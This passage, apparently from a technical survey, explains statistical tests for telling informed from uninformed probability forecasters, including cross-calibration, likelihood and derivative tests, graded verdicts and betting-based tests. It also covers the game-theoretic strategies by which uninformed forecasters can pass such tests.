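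One such rule selects the days on which A's forecast is at least ten points above B's. If there were infinitely many such days and both forecasters were calibrated on them, the frequency of rain would have to approach both the average of A's forecasts and the average of B's. This is impossible because the averages are at least ten points apart, so two forecasters who are calibrated on these days can disagree this much only finitely many times. The same reasoning works for any positive gap. Sorting days by forecast profile is a simple check of this kind, and it leads to the same conclusion up to the width of the intervals.

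Dawid used the result to explain what a probability is. If all the forecasters who meet the criterion end up with the same numbers, those numbers can serve as the objective probabilities for that sequence, without imagining the same day repeated many times. They are objective only relative to the information used in the forecasts, so a forecaster with a radar picture and one with only a calendar would arrive at different objective probabilities for the same days.

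Feinberg and Stewart also apply the agreement to the case where one forecaster is informed. Any other forecaster who passes must agree with the informed one, and so must be close to the truth.

### How often an uninformed forecaster can pass

Proposition 2 shows that the test guards against faked knowledge when an uninformed forecaster is tested beside an informed one. For any strategy the uninformed forecaster uses, including a random one, that forecaster fails with probability one under every true law outside a category one set. This holds even if the forecaster knows which of the others is informed, and regardless of what any other uninformed forecasters do.

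A lone forecaster can prepare for any countable list of calibration checks. In a cross-calibration test, however, the days each check covers depend on the informed forecaster's announcements, which depend on the true law. An uninformed forecaster does not know this law, so they cannot prepare for the right checks.

The definition of a category one set of laws depends on a notion of distance between laws. Two laws are near each other if they give almost the same probabilities to everything that will be settled by some distant date, even if they differ completely after that. A set of laws is nowhere dense if every region around any law, however small, contains a smaller region with no members of the set. A category one set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

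The proof uses the fact that two forecasters can both pass only if their forecasts eventually stay close to each other. Suppose A is informed and B is not. A forecasts the true probabilities and passes with probability one, so B has a positive chance of passing only if B has a positive chance of staying close to those probabilities from some day on.

This implies that after some finite history, B is likely to stay close to the truth forever, say with a probability of at least 60%. Without such a history, B would always have a greater than 40% chance of straying at some later time, whatever had happened so far. One could then choose a date by which B had at least a 20% chance of straying, a later date by which it had at least a 20% chance of straying again, and so on. The probability of getting through twenty of these periods without straying would be at most $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. From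 any point on, the probability of never straying again would be zero, so B would stray infinitely often and fail.

Each day has two possible outcomes and finitely many possible forecasts, so there are only countably many finite histories. We therefore need to show only that, for each history, the laws that keep B close after it form a small set.

We can alter any of these laws from some remote date onward by making the chance of rain 100% wherever it was below 50%, and 0% wherever it was 50% or more. With ten intervals, no forecast can be close to both the old chance and the new one. To stay close under both laws, B's forecast on the first day after the change would need a 60% probability of being close to the old chance and a 60% probability of being close to the new one, which is impossible because the two events exclude each other. So B does not stay close under the altered law, even though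 the two laws are identical until the change. Because the change can come arbitrarily late, every law under which B stays close has laws arbitrarily near it under which B does not.

It remains to show that laws close enough to one that defeats B also defeat B. If B is likely to stray under a law, it is likely to do so by some finite date, so it is also likely to stray under any law that gives nearly the same probabilities up to that date. This argument can fail when a true chance falls exactly on the boundary between two intervals, but Feinberg and Stewart show that the laws for which this happens form a category one set.

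### What "category one" does and does not promise

Category one defines a sense in which a set of laws is small without requiring a probability distribution over laws. Feinberg and Stewart would have had trouble stating their result in percentages, because saying that a strategy fails under 99% of laws requires such a distribution, and there is no uniform one over all possible laws of the weather. Dekel and Feinberg (2005) introduced category one to expert testing in their work on forecasters who state a complete theory at the start.

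Suppose someone tells B the true probability of every event that will be settled in the next thousand years. Even if these probabilities fit a law in a given nowhere dense set, some law outside the set fits them too. So B can never establish from a finite list of probabilities that the true law is in the set.

But a category one set can have a high probability. To build an example, we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and cut out an open interval around each one, with length 0.005 around the first, 0.0025 around the second, and so on, halving each time. The cuts have a total length of at most 0.01, so at least 99% of the interval from 0 to 1 is left. What is left is nowhere dense, because every stretch of the line, however short, contains a fraction and therefore part of a cut. We then start again from the full interval with cuts that total at most 0.001, then 0.0001, and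 so on, and combine everything that was left each time. The combined set is category one but has length 1, so a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 lands in it with probability one.

Feinberg and Stewart's Proposition 3 gives an example from forecasting. Suppose a forecaster announces the probabilities given by one fixed law every day, without randomizing. The weather sequences on which this forecaster is calibrated form a category one set. But if the law is true, Dawid's 1982 theorem implies that the weather sequence will be in that set with probability one.

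With five equal intervals, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated if the frequency of rain ends up between 40% and 60%. Tosses of a fair coin produce such a sequence with probability one. The set of such sequences is topologically small only because any record, however balanced so far, could be followed by unbroken rain. For forecasts that vary, the proof uses a continuation in which it rains when the forecast is below a certain level and stays dry when it is above.

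Proposition 3 also shows that a category one bound can mean little by itself. It implies that someone who follows the wrong law passes the ordinary calibration test only under a category one set of true laws. Dekel and Feinberg call a test with this property and no Type I error "good", yet Foster and Vohra's random forecaster passes the calibration test on every sequence. A test can therefore have only small exceptions for forecasters who don't randomize and still fail completely against those who do. Proposition 2 is much stronger because it also covers random strategies.

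Even so, it matters which laws are in the exceptional set. If the chance of rain is the same every day and B copies A's last forecast, B agrees with A from the second day on and so passes. Every law with a constant chance of rain is therefore an exception to Proposition 2 for this strategy.

B can do better with a more elaborate copying rule. Suppose the chance depends only on the weather of the last $k$ days, for some $k$ that B does not know. B first assumes that $k$ is zero and copies A's last forecast. If A's forecasts contradict this, B assumes that only yesterday's weather matters and repeats what A said the last time yesterday's weather was the same. If A's forecasts contradict that too, B looks at the last two days, and so on. B makes only a limited number of mistakes for each value of $k$ and never has to go beyond the true value, so B makes finitely many mistakes in total and passes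 with probability one.

This single strategy passes under every law with a finite memory, including many of the models a statistician would try first. Together, these laws still form a category one set, because any of them can be altered after a remote date so that it needs a longer memory. "Most laws" in Proposition 2 therefore means mostly laws that keep changing in ways nobody could learn from the past. When the law is simple enough to copy, B can pass alongside A, though B would be useless to the tester if A left.

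Some tests make a similar exception by sometimes failing informed forecasters. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, constructed a calibration-based test for a single forecaster that no uninformed forecaster can manipulate. It avoids the impossibility theorem by failing informed forecasters when the true law belongs to a category one set, which is small in a topological sense. Stewart's likelihood test makes the same kind of exception, but its exception includes processes that a tester could learn quickly, so a tester who expects the weather to follow a simple pattern would not consider it small.

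### How the guarantees compare with those of the likelihood test

Both tests use the same public record of outcomes and forecasts, but their guarantees differ.

| | Likelihood comparison | Cross-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | One leader, unless the products are equal | A pass or a fail for each forecaster |
| Informed forecaster | Very likely to win, unless the rival is nearly right | Passes with probability one |
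| Each strategy of an uninformed rival | Likely to lose under at least one true law | Fails under all but a category one set of true laws |
| Time needed | At most $K$ days of appreciable error by the rival, with the same $K$ for every law | Finite for a given strategy and law, but with no common limit |
| If both are wrong | One still leads | Both can fail |

To illustrate the last row, suppose again that a fair coin toss decides whether it rains, and that A always says 70% and B always says 10%. With five equal intervals, A's forecast falls in 60–80% and B's in 0–20%, but it rains 50% of the time. Both fail, though A would win under the product rule.

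Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem has the advantage of a common time limit for all laws and strategies, because it does not require the test to distinguish the informed forecaster from a rival whose forecasts are within ε of the truth. Feinberg and Stewart show that, for a given strategy and a given law outside the exceptional set, there is a date by which the informed forecaster will very probably have a better score. But that date depends on the law and the strategy, and the tester knows neither. Suppose that the true chance is 59% every day and B says 60–80%. B will fail eventually, but the tester has to distinguish a frequency of 59% from one of 60%, and it takes about 9,700 days for two standard deviations of the frequency to shrink to one percentage point. If the true chance is 59.9%, the corresponding figure is about 960,000 days. The wait grows without limit as the true chance approaches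 60%.

When forecasters give intervals, the test can also miss some errors no matter how long it runs. Suppose the true chance of rain alternates between 61% and 79%. An informed forecaster says 60–80% every day, and so can someone who has noticed only that it rains on about 70% of days, so both pass. If they had to give exact probabilities, the product rule would distinguish the informed forecaster from one who always said 70%, reaching odds of 100 to 1 in about 236 days on average. The tester could instead use narrower intervals, but each profile would then contain fewer days.

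Early mistakes count permanently under the product rule, but profiles that stop recurring don't affect the result of the cross-calibration test. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) study this difference by turning cross-calibration into a comparison. The tester names one forecaster as better only if that forecaster passes and the other fails, and otherwise declares a tie. If one forecaster is informed, this comparison has zero probability of naming the other as better, whereas the product rule can do so, as in the earlier example with a 90% chance of rain on the first day.

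In exchange, the tester has to accept ties even when the evidence seems to overwhelmingly favor one forecaster. In one of their examples, A is certain that the first day will be dry and all later days wet, while B is certain that it will rain every day. The first day is dry, and every later day is wet. B gave a dry first day zero probability, so A wins under the product rule from that day on. Yet both pass the cross-calibration test, because they disagreed about only one day.

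A subtler example avoids such absolute certainties. A thinks it equally likely at the start that it will rain every day and that each day's weather will depend on the toss of a fair coin. B gives rain a chance of $1-1/(t+2)$ on day $t$, which is 67% on the first day, 75% on the second and 80% on the third. Suppose that it does rain every day. After $T$ days, B's product is

$$\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{T+1}{T+2}=\frac{2}{T+2},$$

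while A's never drops below one half. The odds on A are therefore at least $(T+2)/4$ to 1. They reach 100 to 1 after 398 days and go on rising without limit. With five intervals, however, both forecasters say 80–100% from the fourth day on, and both pass. A tester who wants to know which of them had the better theory would do well to use the odds. For someone who only wants a forecast for day 399, the tie does no harm, since B now gives rain a chance of 99.75% and A gives it practically 100%.

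## Choosing between a winner, a tie and a graded verdict

After comparing two forecasters, a tester can name a winner, declare a tie or divide the credit between them. A tester who uses the product rule almost always names a winner, sometimes based on a single day. Suppose A gives rain a 40% chance on the first day, B gives it 100%, and they announce the same number every day after that. If it rains on the first day, B's product stays 2.5 times A's, so the tester names B. If A was the informed forecaster, the tester had a 40% chance of making this error.

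Kavaler and Smorodinsky first list the properties any sensible comparison should have, then ask which tests have them. If the tester may only name a winner or declare a tie, essentially only one test does. Their second paper reaches a similar result for graded verdicts.

### The three requirements

The verdict $T(A,B)$ is 1 if the tester names A, 0 if the tester names B, and ½ for a tie. It may depend only on the outcomes and on the forecasts that A and B actually made.

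Anonymity means that swapping the forecasters swaps the verdict, so that $T(B,A)=1-T(A,B)$. Two forecasters who always agree must therefore tie.

The other two requirements use each forecaster's own probabilities. A's forecasts imply a probability $P_A(E)$ for every event $E$ about the weather, such as "it rains every day" or "it rains on 70% of days in the long run". B's forecasts likewise imply a probability $P_B(E)$. If A is informed, A's probabilities are the true ones.

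A test is error-free if it has no chance of naming the wrong forecaster when one of them is informed:

$$P_A\bigl(T(A,B)=0\bigr)=0\quad\text{and}\quad P_B\bigl(T(A,B)=1\bigr)=0.$$

It may still declare a tie.

A test is reasonable if it gives some credit to a forecaster who allowed for an event that the other ruled out. Suppose $P_A(E)>0$ and $P_B(E)=0$. Then A's probabilities must leave some chance that $E$ happens and the tester names A:

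$$P_A\bigl(E\text{ and }T(A,B)=1\bigr)>0.$$

The same must hold with A and B exchanged.

The rule of always declaring a tie is anonymous and error-free, but not reasonable. The product rule is anonymous and reasonable, but the example with the wet first day shows that it is not error-free.

### The derivative test

The test that meets all three requirements uses the same likelihood ratio as the product rule but has a much stricter condition for naming a winner. The tester names A only if B's product divided by A's tends to zero, and B only if the inverse ratio tends to zero. Otherwise the result is a tie. Kavaler and Smorodinsky call this the derivative test because, in measure theory, the limit of such a ratio is the derivative of one probability law with respect to another.

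In the opening example, a wet first day leaves the ratio at 2.5 forever, so the forecasters tie. A dry first day reduces B's product to zero, so A wins. If A is informed, A wins with probability 60% and ties with probability 40%. If B is informed, a tie is certain.

The test is error-free because B can beat an informed A only if its lead exceeds every factor, however large. By the gambler's argument, the chance that B ever leads by a given factor shrinks to zero as the factor grows, so B wins with probability zero. A standard hypothesis test usually risks an error in one direction or the other because it must choose between two hypotheses, and allowing an inconclusive verdict removes both risks.

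To see why the test is reasonable, take an event $E$ that A considers possible and B considers impossible. Consider the set of sequences in $E$ for which B's product settles at 1% of A's or more. B must give this set at least 1% of the probability that A gives it. B gives it zero probability, so A must too. The same argument works for any other positive percentage. So according to A, if $E$ happens, B's product is certain to become negligible beside A's, and A wins.

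### Why there is essentially no other test

In the opening example, the tester must declare a tie after a wet first day to meet the requirements. Naming B would be an error with probability 40% if A is informed, and naming A would be a certain error if B is informed.

To prove the general case, suppose two tests both meet all the requirements, but A gives a positive probability to their reaching different verdicts. According to A, each test names B with probability zero, so there is an event $E$ with $P_A(E)>0$ on which one test names A and the other declares a tie. If B gave $E$ probability zero, reasonableness would require the second test to name A on part of $E$, but it declares a tie on all of $E$. So B gives $E$ a positive probability. Then, if B is informed, the test that names A on $E$ errs with positive probability, which contradicts the assumption that it is error-free.

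Kavaler and Smorodinsky conclude that no anonymous, reasonable test that differs from the derivative test is error-free. Two tests count as the same here if they differ only on events that both forecasters consider impossible.

The probability of error in this theorem may be tiny, but it can be made close to one if the test also ignores any initial stretch of the record in which both forecasters gave what happened a positive probability. The derivative test ignores such stretches, since multiplying a ratio by a fixed number does not affect whether it tends to zero.

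Any other anonymous, reasonable test that ignores the start of the record must sometimes name the wrong forecaster. Along nearly every sequence where this happens, the probability of the error, given the history so far, approaches one, so it eventually exceeds 99%. Two new forecasters could both predict the history up to that point with certainty and afterwards forecast as the old ones did. Because the test ignores the opening days, it would have a more than 99% chance of error from the start when comparing these two.

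In the terms of the uniqueness theorem, the comparison built from cross-calibration is error-free but not reasonable. It gives a tie when both forecasters pass, and any comparison built the same way from a single-forecaster test with no Type I errors is also error-free. In the earlier example of endless rain, A gave that sequence a probability of one half and B gave it zero, so a reasonable test would have to name A. The cross-calibration comparison gives a tie because B's small daily losses do not show up in the frequencies, so both forecasters pass.

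### Why no test always finds the informed forecaster

A tester would like a stronger guarantee, that an informed forecaster beats any uninformed one with probability one. Kavaler and Smorodinsky call a test with this property ideal and prove that no test has it for all pairs of forecasters.

If every event that A considers impossible is also impossible according to B, no test can be certain to identify the informed forecaster both when it is A and when it is B. Suppose a test were certain to name A whenever A is informed. A would then consider any other verdict impossible, and so would B. The test would therefore still be certain to name A if B were the informed one. In the opening example, B rules out everything that A rules out, because B considers only sequences with a wet first day possible, and A gives any set of those sequences 40% of the probability that B does.

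An ideal test exists for a class of forecasters exactly when any two of them with different probabilities are mutually singular, meaning that one considers some event certain and the other considers it impossible. The condition is necessary because, with an ideal test, "the tester names A" is such an event. It is sufficient because the derivative test then names the informed forecaster with probability one.

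Two forecasters meet this condition if each gives the same probability every day and their probabilities differ. If A always says 70% and B always says 50%, A is certain that it will rain on 70% of days in the long run, while B is certain that it won't. Even constant forecasts of 50% and 50.1% are mutually singular, though telling them apart would take a very long record.

For forecasts that change from day to day, Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, gives a criterion based on how much the forecasters disagree in total. If A says $p$ and B says $q$, their disagreement that day is

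$$(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2+(\sqrt{1-p}-\sqrt{1-q})^2,$$

which is roughly the square of the gap between them when both are near 50%. Suppose A is informed and B never rules out anything that A considers possible. If the total disagreement is infinite, the evidence against B grows without limit and the derivative test names A. If the total is finite, they tie.

For example, suppose the chance of rain is 50% every day. A always says 50%, while B's error on day $t$ is $40/t$ percentage points, so B says 90%, 70%, 63.3%, 60% and so on. The squares of these errors have a finite sum, so the result is a tie. A's average log lead never exceeds 0.73, equivalent to odds of about 2 to 1. If B's error is $40/\sqrt t$ points instead, B says 90%, 78.3%, 73.1%, 70% and so on. The squares now have an infinite sum, so A eventually wins, but the average log lead takes about 430,000 days, or nearly 1,200 years,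 to reach the equivalent of 100 to 1 odds.

B's forecasts approach the true probabilities in both cases, which is the only way a rival can tie with an informed forecaster.

### The graded test

The derivative test also has a practical drawback. Unless a forecaster gives a zero probability to something that happens, the tester never reaches a verdict on any particular day, because a ratio that has been falling for years might still level off. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky therefore let the tester announce a grade every day. If $f$ and $g$ are A's and B's products so far, A's grade is

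$$\frac{f}{f+g},$$

and B gets the rest. If both products are zero, each gets one half. This equals the probability that A is informed in the Bayesian version of the product rule.

| Forecasts and outcomes | Product rule | Derivative test | A's grade in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 100% on day 1, then the same; day 1 wet | B | Tie | 0.29 |
| The same forecasts; day 1 dry | A | A | 1 |
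| A 70%, B 50% every day; 70% of days wet | A | A | 1 |
| A 60%, B 10% every day; half of days wet | A | A | 1 |

The 0.29 in the first row is $0.4/(0.4+1)$. Kavaler and Smorodinsky suggest reading the grade as the bias of a coin that the tester could toss to decide whose advice to follow. In this example, the tester would follow the informed forecaster with probability 71%, whether that is A or B. Under the product rule, the tester would always follow B if B were informed, but would follow A only 60% of the time if A were informed.

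The requirements now limit how low a forecaster's grade can fall. Take any $\varepsilon$ below one half and any event $E$ on which A's grade ends below $\varepsilon$. The graded test is error-free in the sense that

$$P_A(E)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,P_B(E).$$

If A is informed, for instance, the probability that A's grade ends below 0.05 is at most 1/19, or about 5.3%. In the first row of the table, A's grade is below 0.3, so the limit is 3/7, or about 43%, and the actual probability is 40%. The product rule in effect gives A a grade of zero in that row, and the 40% probability then exceeds the limit of about 11% for grades below 0.1.

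Reasonableness requires that if B gives an event a positive probability and A gives it less than $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as much, then B also gives a positive probability to the event happening together with A's grade ending below $\varepsilon$. This condition and the previous one also hold with A and B swapped.

Together these conditions determine the long-run grade. Suppose that on some event $E$, which A considers possible, the graded test puts A above 0.7 while another test that meets the requirements puts A below 0.6. Since the graded test is error-free, B gives $E$ at most 3/7 of the probability that A does. But reasonableness requires the other test to put A above 0.6 on part of $E$ whenever this ratio is below 2/3, which contradicts the assumption that it puts A below 0.6 throughout $E$. The same argument applies with the tests swapped, so their long-run grades must agree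 except on events that both forecasters consider impossible.

The theorem does not restrict the grade on any particular day. A tester could announce 0.5 for the first million days, switch to $f/(f+g)$ and still meet every requirement. Using $f/(f+g)$ on day 100 therefore needs another justification, such as the Bayesian interpretation. Kavaler and Smorodinsky do show that their formula settles at a predictable pace. Their guarantee has the same form as the one for the product rule, but instead of only being ahead on day $n$, the informed forecaster ends with a grade above $1-\varepsilon$, and from day $n$ on the grade stays within $\varepsilon$ of its value on that day.

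### A win is only relative

The last row of the table is the earlier example in which a fair coin decides the weather. A wins under all three tests, although neither forecaster is informed. Kavaler and Smorodinsky use this example to stress that their tests only compare forecasters with each other, so a grade of one half could mean that both are excellent or both are useless.

Their requirements do not even settle who should win when both forecasters are wrong. They describe another ideal test for forecasters who never change their number. Under this test, a forecaster wins if their number equals the long-run frequency of rain, and otherwise the result is a tie. If a fair coin decides whether it rains, A's constant 60% and B's constant 10% tie under this test, but A wins under the derivative test. The two tests are still equivalent for such forecasters in the sense of the uniqueness theorem,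 because A and B both consider it impossible that rain will fall on exactly half of the days in the long run.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky defend relative verdicts on the practical ground that someone who dismisses their only forecaster has to rely on their own unsupported beliefs, which may be worse. A is the better choice for a person who must act on either 60% or 10%. But it would be a mistake to read A's grade as the probability that A is informed without good reason to think that one of the two forecasters is.

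An absolute verdict has to judge each forecaster separately against the outcomes. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, does this with imaginary bets. For each forecaster, a sceptic starts with one dollar and bets on the weather at odds that forecaster considers fair, without going into debt. By the gambler's argument, the sceptic has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars if the forecaster is informed. Vovk uses a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which more than 100 dollars is decisive evidence against the forecaster.

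Two forecasters who keep disagreeing cannot both survive this test, a result known as Jeffreys's law. The sceptic has a betting strategy that guarantees, on every sequence of outcomes,

$$\sqrt{K_AK_B}=\prod_t\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_tq_t}+\sqrt{(1-p_t)(1-q_t)}},$$

where $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the sceptic's holdings against A and B, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are their forecasts on day $t$. The denominator is less than 1 whenever the forecasts differ. For 60% and 10% it is 0.845, so the left side grows by about 18% a day and passes 100 on day 28. By then at least one forecaster stands decisively discredited, whatever the weather and whether or not either is informed. To achieve this, the sceptic bets against both as if the chance of rain were 29%.

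| Wet days out of 28 | A's grade | Sceptic's dollars against A (60%) | Sceptic's dollars against B (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Almost 1 | 0.12 | 107,000 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 287 | 44 |
| 3 | Almost 0 | 192,000 | 0.07 |

With eight wet days, B gets 87% of the credit in the comparison, but on Jeffreys's scale the sceptic has decisive evidence against A and very strong evidence against B. With 14 wet days, the sceptic loses most of the dollar staked against A, even though A keeps forecasting 60% and it rains on only half the days, as expected from a fair coin. A low balance shows only that this series of bets failed. If the chance of rain really is 50%, a sceptic who bets against A on that basis will need about 226 days, on average, to reach 100 dollars.

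## Testing when perhaps none of the forecasters knows anything

An uninformed forecaster is most likely to fail a cross-calibration test when an informed forecaster takes it too. In the earlier weather example, a hidden coin toss sets each day's chance of rain at 90% or 10%. A forecaster who always says 50% fails when tested alongside one who has seen the coins. But if neither has seen the coins and both always say 50%, both pass, because only one forecast profile occurs and it rains on about half the days. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of why a lone forecaster can fake knowledge applies again here, since neither forecaster knows which law Nature drew.

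A tester often can't be sure that any forecaster is informed. The product rule doesn't help in that case because, as Feinberg and Stewart point out, it only ranks the forecasters. They also examine cross-calibration, where the result depends on what the uninformed forecasters know and how they randomize. An uninformed forecaster who knows the others' strategies can pass. Several who share a source of random numbers can all pass together. If each randomizes separately, a stricter version of the test stops them from passing together, except on a topologically small set of weather sequences.

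A strategy here is a complete plan that includes the probabilities of any random choices but not their outcomes. Forecasters who randomize separately may still have agreed on their strategies beforehand.

### One forecaster who knows the others' strategies

A lone forecaster, B, can pass the ordinary calibration test with five equal intervals in the following way. Suppose that B's 20–40% days include three more wet days than a 40% frequency, the boundary between the two intervals, would imply (an excess of 3), and that B's 40–60% days include one too few (an excess of −1). Whichever of these intervals B names today, rain will add 0.6 to its excess and a dry day will subtract 0.4.

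B says 20–40% with probability ¼ and 40–60% with probability ¾, because these odds make the average excess zero:

$$\tfrac14(3)+\tfrac34(-1)=0.$$

Adding $x$ to an excess $e$ changes its square by $2ex+x^2$. The weather cannot depend on today's draw, so $x$ is the same whichever interval B draws, and $2ex$ averages to zero. The sum of the squared excesses therefore grows by at most 0.36 today, on average, whether or not it rains. For other boundaries the limit is at most 1. After $T$ days the sum is at most about $T$, so each excess is at most about $\sqrt T$, which becomes negligible compared with $T$ as $T$ grows.

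If some interval already has an acceptable record, B simply names it. If none has, there is always a pair of neighbours with the lower one too wet and the upper one too dry, because the lowest interval can't be too dry and the highest can't be too wet. (For intervals that B names only rarely, B first divides each excess by a suitable power of the number of days behind it.)

When there is a second forecaster, A, whose strategy B knows, B keeps a separate record for each combination of A's interval and B's. B doesn't know what A will announce today but knows the odds, and can weight the records accordingly. Feinberg and Stewart observe that once the others' strategies are fixed, cross-calibration becomes a test of one forecaster's calibration on randomly chosen days. Ehud Lehrer had shown in 2001 that a forecaster can manipulate tests of this kind. Feinberg and Stewart add that the same is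 true of any test of forecasts made one period at a time, as long as it has no Type I error.

However, B's strategy has to fit A's. No single strategy works against every A, because A might be informed. But B can always prepare for a known set of rivals, so a tester who insists on passing every informed forecaster can at best hope to fail all but one of the uninformed ones.

### Two forecasters with one source of random numbers

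Suppose A and B are both uninformed and together draw up a long list of random digits before the test starts. Each day, both follow the recipe for a lone forecaster, using the next digits on the list to make the draw. On the day described above, the result would be very different if they drew separately with the same odds.

| | Both say 20–40% | Both say 40–60% | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
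| Shared list | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Separate draws | 6.25% | 56.25% | 37.5% |

With the shared list, A and B always name the same interval, so the only profiles that occur are those in which they agree. The frequency of rain in each profile is the same as it would be for a lone forecaster. Both pass the ordinary cross-calibration test on every weather sequence, provided the weather does not depend on digits they have yet to use. To the tester, they look like two informed forecasters, who would also agree every day. A hundred forecasters with copies of the list would all pass too, and AI systems with shared errors could agree similarly without any arrangement.

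Feinberg and Stewart therefore assume that forecasters cannot correlate their random choices. Each forecaster may react to everything the others announced on earlier days, but their random draws on the same day must be independent of one another.

### Separate draws can still defeat the ordinary test

Independence alone isn't enough to protect the tester, because two forecasters can adapt the recipe to separate draws. Suppose the excess is 3 on days when both said 20–40%, −1 on days when both said 40–60%, and zero on days when they disagreed. Each forecaster now says 40–60% with probability $p$, where

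$$3(1-p)^2-p^2=0,$$

which gives $p\approx0.634$. If the excesses on the days of disagreement are $a$ and $b$, the left side gains a term $p(1-p)(a+b)$. There is still a solution, because the expression is 3 at $p=0$ and −1 at $p=1$. A and B can each work out $p$ from the public record and then draw separately. As before, today's weather cannot increase the squared excesses by more than a small amount on average.

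On days when one forecaster says 20–40% and the other says 40–60%, this recipe pushes the frequency of rain towards exactly 40%. Both forecasters pass, whatever the weather does, because their intervals share that boundary.

### The strict test

Feinberg and Stewart's strict cross-calibration test closes the loophole by using intervals that don't overlap. With five intervals, the first runs from 0% up to but not including 20%, the second from 20% up to but not including 40%, and so on. Only the last includes both its ends. For every profile $l$ that recurs forever, forecaster $j$ must have

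$$\frac{l^j-1}{n}\le\liminf_{T\to\infty} f^l_T\quad\text{and}\quad\limsup_{T\to\infty} f^l_T<\frac{l^j}{n},$$

where $f^l_T$ is the frequency of rain in that profile up to day $T$. For the last interval, the second condition allows equality. A frequency that settles at 40% now counts for the forecaster who said 40–60% and against the one who said 20–40%.

Their Proposition 4 concerns $M \ge 2$ uninformed forecasters who may use any strategies but randomize independently. The weather sequences on which at least two of them have a positive probability of passing together form a category one set. Corollary 1 restates this for the laws that generate the weather. For all but a category one set of true laws, at least $M-1$ of the forecasters fail with probability one. The corollary follows from Dekel and Feinberg's earlier result that a category one set of sequences can have positive probability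 under only a category one set of laws.

The proof again starts from the agreement between two forecasters who both pass. Since the strict intervals share no boundaries, the two must eventually name the same interval every day, not just neighbouring ones.

Forecasters who randomize independently are unlikely to agree forever unless they nearly stop randomizing. Suppose that each day two forecasters each choose the same favoured interval with probability 99% and the same alternative with probability 1%. They agree on any given day with probability $0.99^2+0.01^2=0.9802$, but the probability that they agree for 100 days in a row is about 13.5%.

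Feinberg and Stewart make this exact. If two forecasters have a positive chance of passing together, there must be some finite history after which they agree forever with a probability greater than η, for η as close to 1 as one likes. They then follow one particular path of forecasts with a probability greater than

$$1-n(1-\eta).$$

With five intervals and η = 99%, this is 95%. So after that history, the two forecasters behave almost like one forecaster who follows a fixed rule without randomizing. By Proposition 3, such a forecaster is calibrated only on a category one set of sequences. There are only countably many finite histories, and so countably many rules to consider, so the sequences on which at least one of those rules is calibrated still form a category one set.

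This set of exceptions includes many ordinary weather sequences. Suppose A and B both forecast the interval that contains the frequency of rain so far. If that frequency tends to 70%, they both eventually say 60–80% every day and pass the strict test. They don't need shared digits to do this, and a tester with the same record could work out anything they have learned.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, give another reason for caution about topological smallness. They consider a lone forecaster who submits a complete theory at the start, and a test that any such forecaster fails on a topologically large set of sequences, however the theory was chosen. Yet for any probability law over weather sequences named in advance, an uninformed forecaster can make passing very likely on a set of sequences whose probability under that law is as close to one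 as desired. A tester with definite beliefs about the weather could therefore expect the uninformed forecaster to pass.

### Who pays for the strict test

The strict test can reject an informed forecaster. In Feinberg and Stewart's example, the chance of rain on day $t$ is $1/n-1/e^t$, independently of other days, where $n$ is the number of intervals. With five intervals and a start on day 2, the chances are 6.5%, 15.0%, 18.2%, 19.3%, 19.8% and so on. The chance never reaches 20%, so an informed forecaster always names the interval from 0% up to 20%. But the frequency of rain tends to 20%, which belongs to the next interval, so the informed forecaster fails, while a rival who says 20–40% every day passes despite being wrong every day.

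Moving the boundary into the lower interval would only transfer the problem to chances that approach 20% from above.

Feinberg and Stewart describe the strict test's drawback as failing some informed forecasters, but in the topological sense of "most" it fails them under most laws. An informed forecaster fails if the chance of rain keeps returning to just below 20%, a little closer each time, for stretches long enough to outweigh the earlier record. The frequency of rain on the forecaster's 0–20% days then keeps climbing back towards 20%, even if the chance of rain never settles there. One can alter any law after a remote date to add such a stretch, and every law close enough to the altered one will very probably produce a similar stretch. An informed forecaster therefore has a positive chance of passing only under a category one set of laws.

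This makes Corollary 1 much weaker as evidence that the strict test can separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. Under most laws, in the corollary's sense of "most", at least $M-1$ uninformed forecasters fail, but an informed forecaster would fail too. If the chance of rain is 70% every day, the informed forecaster passes easily, but so do two uninformed forecasters who forecast the past frequency of rain. The argument about agreement still holds. If two forecasters pass the strict test and did not share their random draws, they have almost certainly ended up following a predictable rule.

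The single-forecaster tests of Stewart and of Feinberg and Lambert do better by the topological standard, because they fail informed forecasters only under a category one (topologically small) set of laws.

### A theorem that seems to contradict Proposition 4

A year after Feinberg and Stewart's paper, Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*. According to Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, the result shows that two uninformed forecasters can independently pass a comparative test, even if the tester has unlimited data. They say it extends the impossibility results for a lone forecaster.

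Those earlier results require a test that seldom rejects an informed forecaster. For a record of fixed length, the same requirement is enough for two uninformed forecasters to pass by choosing their forecasts at random, separately from each other. The argument uses John Nash's theorem that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium, a set of possibly random strategies where no player gains by changing only their own.

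Suppose the test lasts 100 days, permits finitely many forecasts, and passes any informed forecaster with probability at least 95%, whatever the true law and whatever the other forecaster does. Now imagine a four-player game between forecasters A and B, who each want to pass, and two Natures. The first Nature chooses a weather sequence to make A fail, and the second chooses one to make B fail. Each forecaster's plan covers every possible history, so we can calculate A's chance of passing on the first sequence and B's chance on the second.

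In an equilibrium, the first Nature uses some lottery over sequences. A could treat this lottery as the true law and announce the probabilities it implies, which would give at least a 95% chance of passing, so A's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. The first Nature cannot lower A's chance by switching to another sequence. A therefore passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence, given B's strategy. The same reasoning applies to B, so on any actual weather sequence both pass with probability at least 90%, even though they draw separately.

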